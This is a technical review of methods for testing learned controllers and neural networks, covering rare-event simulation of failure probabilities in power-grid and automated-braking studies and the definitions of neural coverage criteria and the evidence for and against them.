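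### A stable estimate that is too low

Suppose the controller in the forecast example also fails when demand is more than 3.5 standard deviations below the forecast, perhaps because voltages rise too far. The true failure probability is now 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who doesn't know about the second region still samples around 4 standard deviations above the forecast and gets about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about an eighth of the true value.

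The mistake doesn't show in the output. The sampler reaches the second region about once in 3 × 10¹³ draws. A draw that landed there would have a weight above three billion, and the estimate would jump. Until that happens, the weights are well behaved and the reported relative error after 450 draws is still about 10%. The estimate is correct on average only because the average includes these extremely rare draws.

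Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that a sampler of this kind can underestimate the failure probability whenever it centres on only one of two failure regions. As failures become rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of that region alone while the calculated error stays small, and repeating the run with the same sampling distribution q gives the same wrong answer.

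Defensive sampling caps the weights, but it finds the second region no faster than plain sampling does. If half of the 450 draws come from the real distribution, the chance that any of those 225 lands in the second region is only about 5%.

The problem also appears in a numerical test in Arief and colleagues' longer paper. The test had two inputs and a failure set with two regions, and each method used 30,000 samples. A cross-entropy sampler with a single bell curve found only one region and consistently estimated about half the true probability, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two bell curves did well, but choosing two requires some idea of how many regions there are.

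Rare-event simulation therefore still requires coverage, but only of the parts of the operating region that contribute substantially to the failure probability, which together are much smaller than the whole. A tester cannot tell from the sampler's own error estimate whether it has reached all of them.

### An upper limit that allows for missed regions

Arief and colleagues' solution, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation or Deep-PrAE, gives an upper limit on the failure probability instead of an estimate. It relies on dominating points, which are the most likely failures in different parts of the failure set. For normally distributed inputs with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, a set of points a is sufficient if every failure x satisfies

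(a − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

for at least one of them. Geometrically, each point a has a flat boundary through it, and every failure must lie on the far side of at least one such boundary. In the forecast example, the dominating points are 4 and −3.5. Drawing half the samples around each gives the correct probability with a 10% error after about 680 runs.

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) search for the most likely failures of a network, where a failure means that its output exceeds a threshold. An optimisation program finds the most likely failure, removes everything beyond a flat boundary through that point, and repeats the search on what is left until no failures remain. This requires an explicit formula for the output, which the network's weights provide. A complete controller in a simulator has no such formula,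 so Deep-PrAE first learns an approximation of the failure set.

1. Simulate a first batch from any sampler and label each run safe or failed.
2. Mark as safe the whole box between the normal state and each safe sample.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then shift its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the marked boxes.
4. Find the dominating points of the region it labels as failure.
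5. Draw around all of them and estimate the weighted probability of that region.

Step 2 assumes that failures are monotone, meaning that if a situation causes a failure, so does any situation at least as extreme in every input. If a sample is safe, all milder situations must therefore be safe too. The learned failure region thus contains every true failure, so its probability is at least the true failure probability.

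Arief and colleagues call the resulting guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate. It requires

P(estimate < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ

with a number of samples that grows only as a power of ln(1/p). An ordinary certificate would also limit how far the estimate could be above p. Ordinary importance sampling in effect counts an unvisited region as safe. Deep-PrAE counts it as a failure region unless a safe sample rules that out, so poor data make the limit loose instead of wrong.

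In the two-input test, Deep-PrAE started from the samples of the cross-entropy version that had missed a region, but its bounds still contained the true value. A simpler version that used the boxes without a neural network produced 64 dominating points where two were enough, and its upper bound was up to 100 times looser.

The guarantee requires that the tester knows the input distribution, that extreme inputs become rare quickly, as they do in a normal distribution, and that failures are monotone. Monotonicity is the hardest of these to defend for a learned controller. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found classifiers whose answer changed after a tiny change in the input, so a network may fail in a small region and work again beyond it. Grids aren't always monotone either, because extra demand at one bus can relieve a line that carries power away from it. If failures aren't monotone, a box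 that step 2 marks as safe may contain failures, and the upper limit can be too low.

Arief and colleagues' bound on how loose the limit can become includes a gap between samples that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n samples and d inputs. Like the fill distance, this gap takes many more samples to reduce as the number of inputs grows.

### From aircraft to automated braking

Researchers applied these methods to aviation and automated driving before the recent grid studies. Kim and Kochenderfer applied the cross-entropy method to aircraft collision risk in 2016, and O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to automated vehicles in 2018. Innes and Ramamoorthy wrote in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (2022) that such work often varied only the initial conditions of an encounter and did not sample the vehicle's own perception errors.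 In 2020, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer used adaptive stress testing on neural network controllers that use camera images to steer.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested an automated braking system with a learned obstacle detector and a hand-written controller. In the simulation, one car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h until the car in front brakes. The controller brakes hard if the detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash.

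Simulated images look too unlike real ones to test a detector that learned from street photographs. The researchers therefore replaced the detector with a small network that predicts the chance of a detection from the other vehicle's type, position, angle and visibility. They compared three ways of sampling the missed detections:

| Sampler | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
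| Detector misses half of all frames | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Same, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Cross-entropy, misses depend on distance | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The sampler that caused the most crashes gave by far the worst estimate. It made the detector miss the other car even at long distances, which is very unlikely and not necessary for a crash. The adaptive sampler learned to leave detections nearly unchanged at long distances and reduce them only at the distances where braking matters. The adaptive sampler used ten rounds of 100 runs before the final batch.

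The standard errors would have misled anyone choosing between the fixed and adaptive samplers. Over ten repetitions, the standard error was 18% of the estimate for the fixed sampler at 100 runs and 76% for the adaptive one. Raising the number of runs to 1,000 multiplied the fixed sampler's estimate by 18,000. Even the adaptive estimate is only a rough order of magnitude, and the researchers could not check it by plain sampling because the true probability was too small.

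The experiment also shows that the probability of a single failure path can be much lower than the overall failure probability. A typical crash path from the adaptive sampler had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, several thousand times less than the estimated total failure probability.

The larger uncertainty is in the substitute for the detector. It was only moderately good at predicting which vehicles the real detector would miss, scoring 0.78 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1. It also treats misses in successive frames as independent once the vehicle's position and the other inputs are fixed. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate the rarity of crashes with a detector that misses 1% of frames and must miss 20 in a row for a crash to occur, which gives a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if glare that hides a car in one frame hides it in all 20, the probability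 is close to 1%. The researchers acknowledge that their inputs leave out weather, time of day and reflections from the road.

### Line faults that overload other equipment

The recent grid studies estimate how often a brief fault on one line overloads equipment elsewhere. Ordinary N-1 analysis checks the grid's state after it has settled, but power can swing between generators for several seconds before then.

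Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies*, studied a model of the Israeli transmission grid with 32 buses and 36 lines. Their simulation uses a linear form of the swing equation,

mᵢθᵢ″ + dᵢθᵢ′ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = pᵢ,

where θᵢ is the voltage angle at bus i, mᵢ its inertia, dᵢ its damping and pᵢ the power it supplies or draws. The buses behave like weights joined by springs, and βᵢⱼ is the stiffness of the line between i and j. A fault weakens or removes one spring for a random time. The danger score adds up the seconds that each monitored line spends above its limit. The cross-entropy sampler learns which lines and fault durations give high scores.

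*Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a 118-bus grid with 177 lines and adds random noise at both ends of the faulted line to represent effects that the swing equation omits. The table gives the probability that a random fault causes more than 10 seconds of overload in total, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Grid model | Cross-entropy | Plain sampling |
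|---|---|---|
| Israeli grid | 0.00042 (10,000) | 0.00041 (50,000) |
| 118 buses, with noise | 0.002121 (12,500) | 0.002120 (50,000) |
| 118 buses, no noise | 0.0000021 (12,500) | 0.0000019 (50,000) |

For the Israeli grid, the cross-entropy calculation took nearly two hours, compared with about ten for plain sampling. This is a useful saving, but the calculation is still too slow for real-time use. The savings on the 118-bus grid are smaller than they appear in the table because the sampler also used 3,000 runs to learn where to sample.

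The close agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50,000 plain runs, a probability of 0.00212 has a relative error of about 10%, yet the two estimates differ by only 0.05%. They agree about as closely at the noisy model's other thresholds. Averaging many batches could explain this, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. A single batch of 50,000 runs cannot produce the plain-sampling figure in the last row, since even one overload would give 0.00002. Almada and colleagues point this out and don't use the figure as evidence of accuracy. Estimating that probability to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 48 million runs, so the only very rare estimate in the table has no independent confirmation.

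Adding the noise raised the probability by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers chose the strength of the noise without fitting it to measurements or to a detailed simulation, and they say their results don't show whether the version with noise or the one without is closer to reality. Even perfect agreement between the two samplers could not show which is closer, because both use the same simplified grid.

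*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness on a 240-bus model of the western North American grid. It considers a common, usually harmless event in which a circuit breaker opens one of a line's three phases to clear a fault and closes it again a fraction of a second later. The resulting power swing occasionally overloads a distant line or transformer.

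A detailed electromagnetic simulation takes about half a minute to compute each simulated second. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within 10% requires about 100,000 runs, which would take nearly a year at ten simulated seconds each. The researchers instead fitted two parameters of the fast model, the faulted line's remaining stiffness and the strength of the noise, to detailed simulations. They fitted them using faults on 25 lines at 46 load levels, then tested the result on 25 other lines.

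The usual assumption is that a line with two of its three phases in service keeps two thirds of its stiffness, and both the Israeli and the 118-bus studies used this value for faults of this kind. The fitted stiffness was lower, as electrical theory predicts, and the fitted model matched the detailed simulations substantially better.

The sampler then covered 329 lines, most of which the researchers had never checked against a detailed simulation. They also fitted the model to faults lasting 0.8 seconds. The assumed mean duration is 0.1 seconds, and only one fault in 3,000 lasts as long as 0.8. This may be reasonable, since long faults probably cause most of the overloads, but the fit is less certain for short ones. For each faulted line, the method estimates how likely every other element is to overload, and an operator can use these estimates to choose cases for detailed simulation. Errors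 in the probabilities matter less for this purpose than they would in a safety claim.

The three grid studies test how the grid itself responds to a fault, and none of them contains a learned controller. To test a learned dispatch program, a developer would have to put it inside the simulation, so that its actions change the swings, and then sample loads and faults in the same way. The braking study comes closer to such a test because its failures start with a learned component.

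### Whose probabilities the estimate uses

Every estimate depends on both the simulator's response and the assumed frequencies of the inputs. The 118-bus and 240-bus studies treat all lines as equally likely to suffer a fault and draw fault durations from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 seconds. Under that distribution, a fault lasts longer than one second with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. With a mean of 0.2 seconds, the probability would be e⁻⁵, or about one in 150. Rare failures usually depend on the extreme end of a distribution, where few records exist to check it.

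The results are also conditional on a fault having occurred. To convert an estimate to a yearly rate, an operator would multiply it by the expected number of faults per year, which varies with weather and location. If the relative frequency of faults on different lines changes, importance weights can update the estimate without new simulations, provided the original runs include enough cases from the lines that now account for a larger share of faults.

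Simulator errors are harder to correct. A linear swing model assumes small angle differences between buses, so it is least accurate for the large swings that a search for severe overloads favours. The fixed-voltage models in the Israeli and 118-bus studies also cannot simulate voltage collapse. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct these simulator errors.

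### Training on the failures found

A developer can add the failures found by a search to the training data, as Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis did with the loads that caused their networks' largest violations. If training applies the importance weights, failures with weights near 10⁻⁵ barely affect the controller. Without the weights, rare emergencies are common in the training data, and the controller may get worse in ordinary conditions, as one of Rivera and colleagues' networks did.

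Retraining also makes the old probability estimate invalid. In the forecast example, suppose new training data fix the failures above 4 but create failures below −3.5. The old sampler would find no failures, and the controller would appear to have become safe. The developer has to restart the search from a broad distribution and keep the final estimation runs out of the training data.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2019) uses the failures of earlier versions of a controller, which fail more often, to guide sampling toward likely failures of the final version. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that this assumes the early and final versions fail in similar situations. Training the controller on failures already found weakens that assumption, because the remaining failures are more likely to be of a kind the earlier search missed.

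## Neural coverage criteria: definitions and the evidence offered for them

Neural coverage criteria score a test set by the activations it produces inside the network, whereas a developer can calculate cell coverage or a failure probability without looking inside the controller. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed the first neural coverage criterion in *DeepXplore*, by analogy with program testing. Each neuron turns the outputs of earlier neurons into input for later ones, as each statement in a program does with the results of earlier statements. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the rest. By this analogy, tests should exercise the neurons, because the network's learned rules lie in its weights rather than in code that a programmer wrote.

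Pei and colleagues tested each of 15 networks on ten randomly chosen inputs. The inputs executed 100% of the Python code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in one large image classifier. This is a good argument against using code coverage for networks, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is any better at finding mistakes. The percentages also depend on the cut-off for counting a neuron as activated. Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and counted a neuron only if its output exceeded 0.75.

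One illustration of poor coverage is a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to red objects. Random photographs rarely activate both, so ordinary tests would miss a mistake on a clown with a red nose. Neuron coverage could miss it too, because a photograph of a face and a photograph of a red car together cover both neurons, even though neither picture activates both.

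### Counting active neurons

For a chosen threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

Suppose a small network receives the demand d and the wind output w on a grid, each as a fraction of its maximum, and has three hidden neurons:

- n₁ = max(0, d − w)
- n₂ = max(0, w − d)
- n₃ = max(0, d + w − 1)

Three tests give these outputs:

| Test | d | w | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ |
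|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With t = 0, the tests activate n₁ and n₃ but not n₂, so neuron coverage is 67%. With t = 0.5, only the value 0.6 exceeds the threshold, so coverage falls to 33%. With t = 0.75, coverage is zero.

Test B and a windy state with d = 0.2 and w = 0.6, which activates n₂, are enough to reach 100% coverage at t = 0. Neither test is close to full demand on a windless day, so the network could still fail there.

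### Ranges, extremes and rankings

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with finer measures. They record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divide that range into k equal sections. Then

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons).

If the training data for the small grid network include every combination of demand and wind, each neuron's range runs from 0 to 1. With four sections per neuron, tests A, B and C reach three sections of n₁, one of n₂ and two of n₃, which is 6 of 12, or 50%. The same tests score 67% with two sections per neuron and 23% with ten. Each test can reach only one section of each neuron, so three tests can score at most 30% with ten sections.

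Two further criteria count outputs outside the training range:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

strong activation coverage = (neurons pushed above their range) / (number of neurons).

A test with demand at 1.2 times its previous maximum and no wind gives n₁ = 1.2, which is above that neuron's range. Strong activation coverage is then 1/3 and boundary coverage is 1/6. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in this network, because no output can fall below zero.

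Top-k coverage uses rankings within each layer (k here is a rank, not a number of sections):

top-k coverage = (neurons among the k most active in their layer on at least one test) / (number of neurons).

In the example, n₁ is the most active neuron on tests A and B, and n₃ on test C, so top-1 coverage is 67%. Ma and colleagues also count the distinct patterns that the top-k neurons form across all layers. On two large image classifiers, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns, so the score mostly reflected the number of images.

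### Pairs of neurons

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted modified condition/decision coverage, the aviation criterion that requires each condition to affect a decision independently. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron changes sign if its value before the cut-off at zero goes from negative to non-negative or the reverse. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons if they produce one of these combinations:

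| Criterion | Earlier neuron | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes greatly in value | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | changes greatly in value |
| Value-value | changes greatly in value | changes greatly in value |

No other neuron in the earlier layer may change sign, and a neuron required to change in value must keep its sign. The developer decides what counts as a large change. Each score is the number of covered pairs divided by the total number of pairs in adjacent layers.

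Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, apart from neurons with an output of exactly zero, because every later neuron must be on for one of the two inputs. Sun and colleagues also describe an even stricter criterion that requires a test for every possible on/off pattern of the network, but even small networks have far too many patterns to test.

Sun and colleagues' worked example shows that sign-sign coverage doesn't prove that one neuron independently affects another. Between their two inputs, the first neuron in one layer switches off and the first neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as covered. But the second neuron in the earlier layer also rises from 0 to 2, which their definition doesn't count as a sign change. Its connection to the later neuron has a weight of −7, so it accounts for the whole −14. Switching off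 the first neuron alone would have brought the later neuron to zero, which doesn't count as a sign change either.

### Distance from the training data

*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) calls criteria like these structural, because they count parts of the network. A smaller group of criteria instead measures how far a test input's activations are from those of the training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) calls this distance surprise and defines it in two ways.

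The likelihood version starts from a(x), the list of neuron outputs that input x produces. It then makes a kernel density estimate, with bump K, from the activations of the training inputs xᵢ:

surprise(x) = −ln(average of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over the training inputs).

The distance version of surprise is A/B, with both distances measured between activations. A is the distance from a(x) to the nearest training example that the network puts in the same class as x, and B is the distance from that example to the nearest one in any other class. If A is 2 and B is 4, the surprise is 0.5. This version needs classes, so the researchers used only the likelihood version for two networks that predict steering angles. A grid controller that outputs generator settings would also be limited to the likelihood version.

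To turn surprise into a coverage score, they divide the range from 0 to an upper limit U into n buckets:

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test) / n.

The developer has to choose U because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being a useful test. A photograph of a traffic sign would have high surprise for a network that classifies animals, but the network's output for it doesn't matter. For the likelihood version, the researchers set U by hand at values from 5 to 2,000 for four networks.

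Surprise could help detect unfamiliar inputs, which a softmax probability does not do. But like every activation-based score, it depends on what the network receives as input. If a grid classifier receives only the state before a fault, its activations are the same whichever line then fails, so no score computed from them can show that the contingency is unfamiliar.

### What the early experiments counted as success

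Most early researchers used adversarial images as faults. These are ordinary images with small alterations, often invisible to people, that make a network give the wrong answer. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 of them to the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one network and one attack method, strong activation coverage rose from 13.5% to 27.7% and 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%. They took such increases as a sign that higher coverage might mean a better chance of finding defects.

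However, adding images cannot lower these scores, and the comparison had no control set with 10,000 extra ordinary images. With another attack method, strong activation coverage on the same network stayed at 13.5%.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) ran a more informative control. They altered 1,000 test images with methods used to produce adversarial images, but too weakly to change the network's answers. On all three networks tested, the images altered by one of the two attack methods raised boundary coverage and strong activation coverage more than the full set of 10,000 unaltered test images did. The scores rose in response to unusual activations, whether or not the network made a mistake.

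Sun and colleagues generated pairs of inputs to cover their criteria on ten small digit-recognition networks. They reached at least 86.7% coverage on every criterion, and between 2.4% and 21.1% of the pairs were adversarial. But their program searched for the smallest change to the image that would cover each pair of neurons, much as an adversarial attack does. The search may therefore have contributed as much to finding the adversarial pairs as the coverage criteria did.

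Pei and colleagues did not need adversarial images or correct labels. They ran three networks built for the same task and counted a disagreement as an error by at least one of them. Their program altered an image to increase

The objective is the sum of the other networks' probabilities for the original label, minus λ₁ times one network's probability for that label, plus λ₂ times the output of a neuron not yet activated.

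DeepXplore found thousands of inputs on which networks trained for the same task disagreed. In one example, a steering network turned left on a road photograph but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

The researchers measured what the coverage goal contributed by setting λ₂ to zero, which removes it. In three runs on MNIST, including the goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They counted this as a success because the images were 7% to 30% more diverse. They argue that a raw count of disagreements is a poor measure because many can have the same cause. That is reasonable, but their diversity figure doesn't count causes either. It is the average pixel difference between a generated image and its starting image, so it measures how heavily the program altered the images.

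They offer better evidence that activations reflect an image's content. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 of 84 active neurons, compared with 46 for images of different digits. A test set with more kinds of digit should therefore activate more neurons, although a developer could also find the missing digits by counting labels.

In the surprise experiments, accuracy on unaltered test images was lower for the more surprising ones, which is useful to a developer who can label only a few. Surprise also separated adversarial images from ordinary ones, but how well depended heavily on the layer used. For one attack on the MNIST network, the likelihood version scored 99.6% with one layer and 38% with another, where guessing would score 50%.

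Kim, Feldt and Yoo also retrained networks on 100 adversarial or otherwise altered images drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The widest range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. In the comparison they highlight, accuracy on adversarial digits was 15.6% after training on the narrowest range and still only 28.7% after training on the widest. They report this as a 77.5% improvement, but the two figures imply 84%.

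### A score for spread and correlation

Yuan and colleagues argue that the older criteria lose too much information by sorting continuous outputs into categories, and that neurons in a layer work together. They list eight requirements for a better score. Four concern what it should capture: the exact outputs, the correlations between neurons, and the shape and density of a layer's output distribution. The other four are practical, such as being fast to calculate and having no settings for the user to choose.

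Their own criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses the covariance between the outputs oᵢ and oⱼ of two neurons in the same layer:

cov(i, j) = average of (oᵢ − mean of oᵢ)(oⱼ − mean of oⱼ) over the tests.

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons,

layer score = (1/m²) × (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j),

and NLC is the sum of the layer scores. Tests A, B and C in the small grid network give an NLC of 0.016, which means little by itself. Yuan and colleagues report the increase over the training data's score, and the same 10,000 test images raised it by 0.61 on one network and 404 on another.

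To check whether the score increases with diversity, they compared those 10,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies of only 100 of them. On one network, the noisy copies raised 100-section coverage, the older score, by 27 percentage points, while the more varied real images raised it by 8.5. NLC rose more with the real images (1.03) than with the copies (0.05), as the researchers had expected.

They then used each criterion to guide a search for errors. A program repeatedly altered images by blurring, rotating or restyling them, and kept an altered image only if it raised the score. The table gives the results for one type of network, ResNet50, on two image collections.

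| Guidance | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | ImageNet: errors / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| 100-section coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC guidance found the most errors, and its images scored best on two automatic measures of how natural an image looks. Neuron coverage guidance found fewer errors than random alteration because so few images raised the coverage score.

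The comparison with random alteration is not quite even, because the random search kept the first altered image it made each time, while a guided search could try up to 50 before keeping one. Kept images went back into the pool for further alteration, so changes could accumulate over several rounds, and some of the errors may be on images no camera would produce.

### The dispute over whether NLC measures coverage

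Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage measure. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise adequacy, which did worse than NLC in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The paper's main objections are mathematical, though, and readers can check them by hand.

A coverage score should never fall when a developer adds tests, but the variance of a neuron's outputs can. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a neuron. The mean is zero and the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

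Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they update the score only when it rises. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. In the reverse order, the score reaches 100 and the program ignores the later tests.

The reviewers shuffled real test sets 20 times to see how much this matters. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size matter to a developer deciding whether another batch of tests has raised the score by 5%, but they don't affect a comparison between test sets whose scores differ tenfold.

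Maximising variance also favours the wrong kind of test set. If a neuron's output can range from −10 to 10, the variance is highest when half the tests produce −10 and the other half produce 10, which leaves the values in between untested. The volume of a convex hull has a similar weakness.

Summing across layers is also a problem. Covariance grows with the square of the outputs, so a layer with outputs ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. In the reviewers' tests, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. They recommend reporting each layer separately. They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread, but they accept that this would not solve the other problems. It would also add a new one, because the determinant is zero if any neuron in the layer never changes its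 output.

NLC also has no upper limit, so a developer cannot tell from the score when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues recommend maximising the score rather than aiming for full coverage. They set no maximum because nobody can yet eliminate a network's wrong predictions, and they say the number of tests needed depends on the network and its training data. They add that a maximum can mislead developers. On one network, the CIFAR-10 training images alone brought neuron coverage to 100% at a threshold of 0.2, after which the score could not guide further testing.

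The reviewers agree that a score without a maximum can help a program choose its next test, and they consider the error-search experiment well designed. But they object that such a score gives developers no testing goal. A regulator deciding whether a controller has been tested enough would have the same difficulty, though a maximum of 100% would help only if reaching it meant that few failures remained.

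The two groups also disagree about what makes a good test set. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images should score higher than altered images that cause no errors. The reviewers reply that such alterations push images towards the point where the network changes its answer, which makes the altered images useful tests. To check, they made 101 faulty versions of a network by imitating common developer mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of these versions and the altered ones exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumed ranking either. The reviewers therefore recommend judging coverage criteria by whether they help find real or deliberately inserted faults.

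## Studies of whether neural coverage predicts faults

Neural coverage helps a tester find faults only if test sets with higher scores expose more of them. Since 2019, researchers have checked this on image classifiers and, more recently, on language models. Most found a weak link or none. The results are hard to compare because researchers define faults differently. Some count any image altered to fool the network, others count ordinary images that the network misreads, and one group counts only mistakes that seem to have different causes. Others test whether coverage correlates with robustness (how hard a network is to fool with small changes) rather than with the number of faults.

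### Altered images and ordinary ones

Most of the early evidence for neural coverage came from adversarial images. Li and colleagues (2019), in the short paper *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading*, argued that this evidence shows little about coverage. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, summarise the main finding that adversarial images occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up. A program that searches for them will therefore find some almost anywhere, whether or not it reaches new parts of that space.

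*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) reports that several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of ordinary images that a network misclassifies, although coverage rose with adversarial images.

An adversarial image can activate nearly the same neurons as a nearly identical image and still get a different answer. Testers of neural networks therefore can't assume that inputs activating nearly the same neurons will pass or fail together, as software testers often can for inputs that run the same code.

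An adversarial input to a grid controller would be a set of measurements that an attacker has slightly altered. The controller might also make ordinary mistakes on unusual but real load patterns, and a coverage criterion that responds only to adversarial inputs is of little use for finding those mistakes.

### Robustness across a hundred networks

Dong and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST digits or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each method, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They calculated eight coverage scores for every network on the standard test images.

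Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an image must change before the network's answer can change. They compared it with coverage using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of networks ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / (all pairs).

For neuron coverage, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Only strong activation coverage correlated positively with the CLEVER score, and that correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

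This correlation is weak evidence about test sets, because every network trained on the same image collection was tested on the same images. It measures whether networks whose neurons activate easily are also robust, but a tester usually has one network and wants to know which of two test sets is better.

In a retraining experiment, Dong and colleagues measured how much adversarial images raised coverage and how much retraining on such images changed robustness. They found no positive correlation between the two for any coverage criterion. On CIFAR-10, a larger rise in top-k coverage went with a smaller gain in the CLEVER robustness score. They suggest that retraining is less predictable than fixing a bug because it can produce a substantially different network.

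### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately increased coverage and looked at what happened to the tests. They used six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. For each test set, they took 100 images and ran one of two standard attacks with an additional goal:

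total cost = cost of the attack + λ × (distance of each layer's activations from an even spread).

The program minimises this objective, and a larger λ puts more weight on activating neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. By varying λ and other settings, the researchers produced 2,095 test sets. They counted an altered image as a defect if the network misclassified it. For the steering networks, they divided the steering angle into 25 classes, each covering 2 degrees.

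The researchers calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, using eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Only two correlations were strongly positive, which the researchers defined as at least 0.7. Another 33 were negative, though some were as weak as −0.04. The results depended heavily on the attack. For one digit-reading network at an activation threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 with one attack and −0.16 with the other.

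Higher coverage also usually made the images less natural. The researchers used two automatic measures of realism, which compare images by how a separate network responds to them. Of 64 correlations between coverage and realism, 44 were negative and only one was strongly positive. In 21 of 64 comparisons, test sets with higher coverage had predictions concentrated on fewer classes. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a program that maximises coverage can produce more inputs that the network assigns to those classes.

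According to the paper's abstract, higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that pursuing coverage during an attack makes the attack less successful. With λ at zero, the attacks fooled the networks 65% of the time on average. The rate fell to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. A program with two competing goals will often do worse on each, so these results don't show that the higher-scoring of two existing test sets will find fewer mistakes. Harel-Canada and colleagues caution that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

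### Retraining on images that raise coverage

In *Correlations between deep neural network model coverage criteria and model quality* (2020), Yan and colleagues asked whether coverage helps developers repair a network. They used DeepHunter, a program that alters images, for example by rotating them, blurring them or changing their brightness, and keeps those that raise coverage. Retraining on growing collections of these images did not steadily improve the network. An ordinary adversarial attack, which uses the network's gradients to choose how to alter each image, also found more mistakes than DeepHunter.

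Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and added a dataset of satellite images. None of their quality measures improved at every step as coverage rose. This is a demanding test, because a measure that generally improved but dipped slightly once would fail it.

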